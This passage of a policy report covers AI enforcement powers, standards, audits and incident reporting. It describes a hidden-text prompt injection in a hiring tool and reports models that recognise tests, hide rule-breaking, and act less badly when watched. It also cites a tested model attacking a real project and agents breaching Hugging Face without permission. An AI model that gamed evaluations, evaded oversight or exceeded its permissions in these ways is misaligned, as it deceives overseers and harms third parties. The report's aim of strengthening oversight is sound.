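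The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, can provide some of the missing knowledge. Like CAISI, it depends on developers to give it access to models before release. The government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models but introduced no bill in its first year.

### When a developer refuses

Governments differ in what they could do if a developer refused to let them test a new model that may be unusually good at hacking. The European Commission could demand access if the developer offered the model in the EU. California could do little under SB 53 unless the developer's own framework had promised such a test. In China, the developer would struggle to launch a public chatbot.

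| Government | What it can do if a developer refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|
| European Union | Demand access, fine the developer, restrict or withdraw the model |
| California | Sue for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53; use subpoenas and older laws to seek court orders |
| US federal government | Impose no penalty under the accord; use other powers, such as export controls, where they apply |
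| China | Withhold the filing, order changes, suspend the service, or block a foreign one |
| South Korea | Inspect, order the company to correct or stop a violation, fine it up to 30 million won |
| Japan | Give advice and guidance; use existing laws where they apply |
| United Kingdom | Use existing regulators' powers in their own fields; the AI Security Institute can only ask |

China's regulators have strong leverage only over developers that want to release a model to the public. The Interim Measures do not apply to a company that uses its own model only in-house, so the company could run a dangerous system for months without filing. In California, a large developer would at least have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks. The office could then warn others, but SB 53 would not let it order the developer to stop.

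## How do technical standards turn legal duties into testable requirements?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company and a regulator could disagree about what level is appropriate for a tool that ranks job applicants. A technical standard can settle much of that disagreement in advance.

### How committees write a standard

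ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national delegations with one vote each. One of them proposes a standard, and if enough others agree, a group of experts writes a draft. The committee comments, the experts revise, and the members vote on a final text. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) points out that ISO and IEC respond to their members' proposals instead of setting their own agenda, so a serious risk may go without a standard until a member asks for one. Revisions typically come every five years, though a committee can start one sooner. Most of the standards are behind a paywall because ISO and IEC earn money by selling them.

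In Europe, the process can begin with a request from the European Commission to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its experts come from companies, consultancies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups. Four EU-funded organisations also represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests.

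When the experts finish a draft, CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. Their members then take a formal vote. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its officials attend JTC 21's meetings to explain the law but do not vote or write the text.

### What a certificate shows

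ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. It describes how an organisation should run its AI work, including how to assign responsibility, assess risks and correct mistakes. To certify a company, an auditor examines its records and interviews its staff. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process and follows it, but it does not show that any particular model passed a safety test. In principle, a company could find that its model helps with cyberattacks, have an authorised manager formally accept the risk, and keep its certificate.

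NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is looser. It suggests aims for organisations under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). Organisations choose which parts to use, and NIST does not certify them, so readers learn little from a company's statement that it follows the framework unless the company also publishes what it did.

A test method provides more information about the model itself. It specifies the inputs, the test conditions and how to score the outputs. China's refusal tests for chatbots combine a test method with a pass mark. But a test result applies only to the version tested and the behaviour measured, so an update or a new tool can outdate it.

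Fort found in 2024 that standards bodies had focused first on terminology, then on management and risk, and that measurement and testing still needed more work. It was therefore easier to get a certificate for management and risk practices than for a model's test results, which reveal more about the model.

### Turning "appropriate" into a number

The Commission reviews draft European standards for AI against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a requirement should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources.

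Suppose a committee has to write a cybersecurity clause for the tool that ranks job applicants. One way to attack it is to hide text in a CV, perhaps in white on a white background, that instructs the model to put this candidate first. A first draft of the clause might require "appropriate measures against manipulated CVs", which only repeats the law. A second might require the provider to employ two security specialists. Anyone could check that, but it would not test whether the tool resists the attack.

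A measurable clause might require testers to pick 1,000 CVs at random from those the tool leaves off its shortlist. They then add a hidden instruction to each CV, using a technique picked at random from a published list of 20, and run the tool again. An attack succeeds if the CV now reaches the shortlist. The tool passes if no more than four attacks succeed.

If the committee wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attacks would succeed, it can allow at most four successes in 1,000 attempts. If the true rate were exactly 1%, testers would expect ten successes and would see four or fewer only about 3% of the time. They would see five or fewer about 7% of the time, which is too often for 95% confidence. A test with 50 CVs could not support the claim, because even if every attack failed, the true rate could be almost 6%.

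This clause meets the checklist, but its test measures resistance to only 20 known techniques. Real attackers can invent others and keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who submitted 200 versions of a CV would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one onto the shortlist. The committee could add repeated attempts to the test, but it cannot randomly sample attacks nobody has thought of yet. No accepted method turns test results into the probability that a system will withstand a determined and inventive attacker.

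This problem is harder for general-purpose models. If "appropriate testing" means finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers can prove that it has the ability by demonstrating it, but failing to do so doesn't rule the ability out, because they may not have found the right prompt or tool. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, might eventually settle the question, but Fort reports that NIST lists it among the topics that need more basic science before they can be standardised. NIST considers shared testing practices and incident response plans ready for standards now.

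For some dangers, a standards committee can specify only how much effort testers must put into looking for them. It might require qualified specialists to spend 500 hours searching, with the model's safety filters switched off. A regulator could verify that the testing was done and compare it with other developers' testing, but nobody could tell from the hours how safe the model is.

### The presumption of conformity

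Since 1985 the EU has regulated many products by putting "essential requirements" in the law and leaving the technical details to standards. Under the AI Act, the Commission assesses each standard it has requested and, if the standard is good enough, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It then becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect. Authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise, which is called a presumption of conformity.

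If the clause on manipulated CVs were part of such a standard, a company whose tool passed would not have to prove from scratch that its defences were appropriate. An authority that disagreed would have to explain why. The presumption would not extend to requirements the standard did not cover, such as checking the training data for bias. A company could defend its own method instead of following the standard, but this might cost a small firm more.

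After citing a standard, the Commission can still restrict or withdraw the citation if the European Parliament or a member state objects that the standard does not fully satisfy the law.

The European Commission judged an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system. One reason is that the two documents define risk differently. ISO management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation, which can include missed opportunities, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage its business risks well and hold a valid ISO certificate while neglecting the harm its system might do to people.

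### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The Commission asked for AI standards before the AI Act was even law, but CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI systems |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August |
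| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| October 2026 | The first standard appears, on quality management for AI providers |

The Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and by a year, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July. A European Parliament briefing gives a different date, 29 May, for the legislators' adoption of the postponement. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

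The regulation cites late standards as only one of the reasons, along with delays in issuing official guidance and in setting up national authorities. The standards were also hard to write. In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when suitable standards are missing. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so and preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

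Legislators could also have let the duties begin without standards, since following one is optional. Large companies could then have paid lawyers and engineers to work out their own ways of complying, but smaller ones might have struggled. That is a fair argument for postponement, but postponing the duties meant that the slow work of private committees helped to delay protections written into public law. Companies that sit on a committee may also benefit if its work takes longer, which could give them a reason to delay it, though the Commission's account gives no sign that anyone did so deliberately.

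The standard published in October covers how a provider organises its work. Providers still lack standards for most of the other requirements, including accuracy and cybersecurity.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. Developers of these models have a code of practice instead, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after taking comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk.

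Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter is more specific than the Act, but it leaves important choices to developers. For example, each signatory defines its own risk tiers and explains which it considers acceptable, so two companies can choose different limits for the same danger. The tiers should be measurable so that an outsider can check whether a company stayed within its own limits.

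Signatories can use the code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act if the authorities have found it adequate, but signing does not give them a presumption of conformity. The Act reserves that presumption for documents that have gone through a formal EU procedure, chiefly harmonised standards, and no standards body has voted on the code. Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that codes of practice have "limited legal effect".

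Suppose a signatory ran every test the code calls for, but the AI Office thought the tests too weak. The Office could treat the company's adherence to the code as evidence of compliance and still conclude that the company fell short. If the company had followed a harmonised standard instead, the Office would have to overcome a legal presumption that the company had complied. The code therefore gives developers less certainty, but because the technology changes within months, it may be safer than a presumption tied to a test that no longer works.

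### Private committees and public law

Setting the 1% limit in the invented clause on CVs means choosing how much cheating honest job applicants have to put up with. Critics object that private committees make such choices largely out of public view, and that big companies have the most influence over them.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice support part of this objection. In the James Elliott Construction case, an Irish builder sued the supplier of crushed rock that had damaged a building, and the dispute partly concerned a European standard for such material. The court held in 2016 that it could interpret the standard because harmonised standards form part of EU law. It also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the work of standards bodies.

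In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of several standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly because the standards were under copyright. In March 2024 the court ruled that people's interest in free access to the law outweighed the commercial interests, so the Commission had to disclose the standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, wanted to extend this openness to the drafting process. In July 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It asked the Commission to publish the names of the experts' employers and the consultants' clients, along with the committees' minutes and working documents.

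Outsiders can learn little about any of these. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the participating organisations. Experts also promise not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use unminuted information. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication meant to open up the process, says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

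The Commission disputes that industry dominates JTC 21, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee. But this total does not show how many of the "independent" experts also advise AI companies, which is why the complainants asked who the consultants' clients were. Headcounts also do not measure influence, since an engineer whose employer pays for years of meetings can write more of a standard than a volunteer who attends occasionally.

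Costs give large firms this advantage even if everyone follows the rules. The Commission found in its own evaluation that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of expertise made it hard for groups representing small businesses and the public to contribute. EU funding partly offsets these barriers. The consumer group ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, but this money covers their work on all kinds of standards. Small firms do have some influence, since their representative, Small Business Standards, leads the JTC 21 group responsible for risk and quality management.

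In their reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, an online group and the newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. They also pointed to the public enquiry. The public can object to a draft at that stage, but only once it is complete and the experts have made many of the important choices.

The Commission argued that the court's ruling on access applies only to standards cited in the Official Journal, since drafts have no legal effect. It also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the standards committees, saying they would shut out AI companies whose technical knowledge the committees need. That is a good reason to include industry experts, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers secret. Publishing the experts' names and employers would exclude nobody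 and would not reduce revenue from selling finished standards.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, took a position between the two sides. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had not decided whether the public should also see minutes and lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open and suggested several ways to do so. Because her suggestions are not binding, the Commission can leave the confidentiality rules as they are.

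### Four years instead of six

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a law to cut the average time for producing a European standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the law would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications. It would also let companies use interim results to help show compliance and allow other standards organisations to contribute.

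Even on a four-year schedule, a standard requested in May 2023 would have arrived in May 2027, nine months after the AI Act's first high-risk duties were originally due to begin. Interim results might help more, because a company could start using a finished test while the committee was still debating the rest of the standard.

Speed may also make it harder for small organisations to take part, since they have fewer people to read drafts and attend meetings. The Commission says its proposal would widen participation by smaller firms, but their representatives are not convinced. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three business groups welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small companies.

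## Who checks developers' safety claims, and can the checkers be trusted?

A standard can describe a test precisely, but someone has to run it and report the result honestly. For frontier models, the developer usually does both. Government institutes and outside auditors check some of the developer's work, but they have less access to the company than its own staff do.

### Company tests, government tests and audits

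A developer's own testers have the best access to its models. They can examine every version, change it and retest it within hours. But they work for managers who also want to release the product. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, warns that managers under pressure may narrow the safety team's work or push for early approval to meet a launch date. Close colleagues may also stop questioning one another's assumptions.

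A government institute doesn't profit from a model's release. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have both found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing a model. They mostly test what a particular model can do, not how well its developer manages risk.

An external audit can test a model and also check whether managers followed their own procedure when they approved its release. Much of what people call AI auditing is narrower. In late 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers and tested a model only once. Those with deeper access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence what they tested and published.

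*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private auditors do most of the checking under public supervision. It argues that governments probably can't hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and that it would be better not to concentrate power over AI in one institution.

### How an audit works

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives hackers no useful help and that thieves could not easily steal the model's weights. An auditor checking these claims first agrees with the developer on the scope of the audit. If it covers only the public chatbot, the auditor may correctly find the chatbot safe but miss an internal version that has no filters and can reach the company's servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends examining the company as a whole and letting the auditor widen the scope if something looks wrong.

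Next, auditors need criteria, which may come from a law, a standard or the developer's own safety framework. "No useful help" might be defined as "breaks into no more than two of 50 practice networks". Auditors should write the criteria down before seeing any results, so that nobody can change the pass mark afterwards.

To test the hacking claim, the auditor needs the model with its filters switched off and the records of the developer's own tests. To test the security claim, it needs access logs and interviews with staff. The auditor can protect trade secrets by working on the developer's premises or on locked-down computers. The developer should not see the auditor's test questions, because it could train the model on them. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

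The auditor then repeats some of the developer's tests, tries its own attacks and confirms that customers are using the same model it tested. In this example, the model breaks into one network, which supports the first claim. But the auditor finds in the logs that eight employees could each copy the weights without anyone else's approval, so it rejects the second claim.

The auditor should report these conclusions, how confident it is in them and what it could not examine. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft and have its objections recorded, but cannot rewrite the findings. The developer's board receives the full report, and a regulator may too. The public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

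Afterwards, the developer changes its rules for copying weights and the auditor checks the change. The opinion on hacking may also need review soon, since a new tool or a looser filter could make it wrong within days. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major events such as releases as they happen, and monitoring the model's behaviour automatically.

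### What each level of assurance can detect

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust. Its cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Could detect | Could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in policies | Abilities that need skilled prompting; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
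| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, internal records, interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective use of favourable results; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and records, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
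| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the proposal, METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, carried out one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. The proposal describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026, but both as possibly achievable during 2027 with enough investment.

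Auditors at the two lower levels therefore mostly assume that the developer is honest. They can catch a company's honest mistakes, but they might well pass a company that hid a dangerous model from them. This is a problem because one reason to require an audit is that outsiders don't want to take the company's word.

Finding enough qualified people and persuading developers to let them see closely guarded secrets may be harder than paying for stricter audits. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

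### The audits that governments want

Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Illinois has gone furthest among American states by requiring annual audits of large frontier developers from January 2028. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify any material failures. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

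Law firms already disagree about how much of the law an audit must cover. Cooley reads the duty as covering the whole law, while DLA Piper (2026) reads it as covering only the section on safety frameworks. On the narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether the developer reported its incidents.

On either reading, the audit may also be weaker than it sounds. Illinois lets developers write their own frameworks, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had kept very modest promises. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but *Frontier AI Auditing* found that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria existed for frontier AI. Under the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, the framework and audit requirements begin on the same day in 2028, so people have until then to write better criteria.

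The outside auditors that six companies promised to appoint under the White House accord have no such law behind them.

AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would have the state, rather than the companies themselves, assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers (Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so a company with little revenue could qualify. Developers would have to assess the risk of catastrophe before using a model internally as well as before releasing it.

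The bill would also back these checks with enforcement, since the Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between safety, research and customers, and to have an independent party verify them.

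In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses AB 1, though he expects its drafters to fix some technical problems. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see problems as the staff do, so the state might need to rotate the evaluators. The legislature has not passed either bill, and a draft federal law could displace parts of both.

### Who would license the auditors

Illinois requires auditors to have suitable expertise, but California and Virginia have begun to decide who may call themselves an AI auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two laws California enacted in 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and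 procedures for "independent verification organisations". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses an earlier version of the bill, which concerned a dedicated standards and safety commission.

Virginia has told its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study a licensing system and recommend legislation, which could reach the legislature in early 2027. Neither state has finished criteria for frontier audits. Without them, a register can help catch auditors who lie about who they are, but it can't show whether an auditor is competent. When California's governor signed the bills, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations.

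*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The body could pay its staff more than a government agency could, but the government would approve its standards. Several governments might appoint its board, and many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

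### When the company pays its auditor

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, chose and paid the accountants who approved its misleading books. Most AI developers would also choose and pay their auditors. Illinois tries to limit this conflict of interest. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), an auditor there may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

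That leaves the auditor's interest in being hired again. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and could keep a client for four more years. If a critical report lowered the chance of keeping the client from 90% to 40%, honesty would cost the auditor $2 million on average. If a false report had only a 5% chance of being exposed, the auditor would gain by lying unless exposure cost it more than $40 million. Repeat checks that caught 25% of false reports would lower that figure to $8 million. If someone other than the developer chose the next auditor, honesty would cost the auditor nothing, and even a small penalty would be enough to deter lying.

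Other industries often consider an auditor too dependent on a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of its income. This threshold is hard to apply to a specialist auditor when there are only a handful of frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosing financial ties and making people wait before they move between auditors and developers. But it considers these safeguards insufficient, and calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without depending on the companies they audit.

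### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The most polluting plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams also revisited some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

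The repeat measurements in both groups showed how badly the old system worked. Its auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. This suggests that the incentives changed their behaviour, not that the new system attracted more honest people.

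The plants also polluted less than those under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pollution levels vary between plants). Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were most exposed to penalties once the regulator received accurate reports.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

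### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same, and most of the same remedy could apply. A state could charge each large developer a fee, choose its auditor from an approved list and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. AB 1 would adopt one part of this remedy, the assignment of evaluators. Even Illinois could ask another auditor to repeat a sample of each year's work.

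Repeat checks would be less conclusive for AI, though. A second team in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a legal limit, but two honest teams testing whether a model can help hackers may get different answers because one writes better prompts. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A state would therefore have to judge auditors partly on whether they followed a sound method, which is easier to fake than a measurement.

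Random assignment also works best with many qualified auditors. If only five firms can audit a frontier model, and three of them have recently worked for the developer, the state can choose between only two. A developer may reasonably object to showing its secrets to a different firm every year, so a state might assign each auditor for three years and then replace it.

The regulator's powers matter as well. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, which gave plants a reason to clean up. The threat in Illinois is much weaker. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

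### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, but few people check that the audits take place. Since July 2023, employers there may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio for women is 0.7. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.7 and keep using the tool.

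For a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and found that it did not clearly define either the tools or an independent auditor, so auditors, software sellers and employers largely settled the meaning among themselves.

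Employers also had a reason not to publish. A published ratio of 0.7 might lead to a discrimination lawsuit, while the fine for publishing nothing was at most $1,500 per violation.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Rejected candidates seldom know that an algorithm was involved, so they have little reason to complain. The comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

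Illinois should avoid some of this. Its law applies to a few large companies, defined by revenue and computing power, and the state receives every audit report, so a missing one will be obvious. A poor audit will be much harder to spot unless somebody with technical knowledge reads the report.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private checkers more power. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and each private regulator would write and enforce its own rules for achieving them. One might place staff inside AI companies, while another might monitor the companies' models automatically.

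An auditor checks whether companies follow rules made by others, but a private regulator would write its own rules and could change them within weeks if a new danger appeared. It could also pay enough to attract engineers. The government would measure each regulator's results and withdraw its licence if they fell short. Britain already oversees lawyers in a similar way, with a public board supervising the separate bodies that regulate barristers, solicitors and other legal professionals.

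Critics worry that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by punishing regulators for poor results. That could work for self-driving cars, which crash often enough to reveal a careless regulator within a year or two, but it would work badly for rare disasters. A regulator that tolerated a 1% chance of catastrophe each year would have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years.

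Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled such a market in 2023 and found another difficulty. If the government pays private regulators only for catching unsafe companies, the companies adjust their behaviour to how closely regulators are looking. Regulators then have less to catch and lose their reason to invest in better methods. The researchers recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. The government must again be able to discover what a regulator missed.

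### Models that recognise tests

Even an honest auditor may get the wrong answer if a model behaves differently during a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which were tests. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. That year, Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues also compared 15 openly available models and found that larger ones distinguished tests from real use more clearly.

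A model's ability to recognize tests can change what testers see. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied models that sometimes broke rules and hid it. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The models misbehaved less when the researchers edited that reasoning to strengthen the suspicion, and more when they edited it to weaken the suspicion.

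Suppose a model would take a harmful action in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. An auditor who ran 500 test tasks would expect to see ten harmful actions if the model recognised none of them as tests. If it recognised 99% of them, the auditor would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful actions, and would need about 15,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the model recognised every test, the auditor would see no harmful actions however many tasks they ran.

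Testers can make tasks more realistic, for example by copying them from real use. But realism can be dangerous, as the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 when a model with live internet access attacked a real software project during a test. Testers can also look inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often.

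An AAL-1 audit may entirely miss a model that is holding back during tests, because the auditors have only the connection that ordinary customers use. An AAL-2 auditor would have some access to the model's internals and could look there for signs that it was holding back. The auditor could also compare the test results with records of what the model did in the company's everyday work, where there were fewer signs of a test.

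## What happens after an AI system causes harm or nearly does?

Auditors and testers will miss some dangerous behaviour, which may come to light only when an AI system harms someone or nearly does. Several laws require developers to report such incidents. A report can warn other companies, help investigators find the cause, give a regulator grounds to act and show lawmakers where a rule falls short. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives a more basic reason to require reports: companies may otherwise be reluctant to disclose bad news.

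These aims make different demands on a report. A warning has to arrive within days, even if many facts are missing, while a useful account of the cause may take weeks. A company that expects a regulator to use its report as evidence has a reason to say as little as possible.

### What the law counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and the code of practice for general-purpose models adds deadlines for the companies that signed it.

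| Rule | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat to life |
| New York RAISE | As in California | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |
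| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | As in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Signatories, to the same authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

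The New York and Illinois laws both take effect in January 2027, and Illinois allows 15 days for reporting. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also lets members of the public submit reports, so a company attacked by an AI agent could alert the state itself.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary of the incident. That may be enough for a first alert, but it will rarely explain what went wrong. The EU code also requires follow-up reports until the company has resolved the incident.

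### Who knew what in the summer of 2026

The events behind the Hugging Face hack began long before anyone outside OpenAI could have heard of it. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date | What happened |
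|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 11 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
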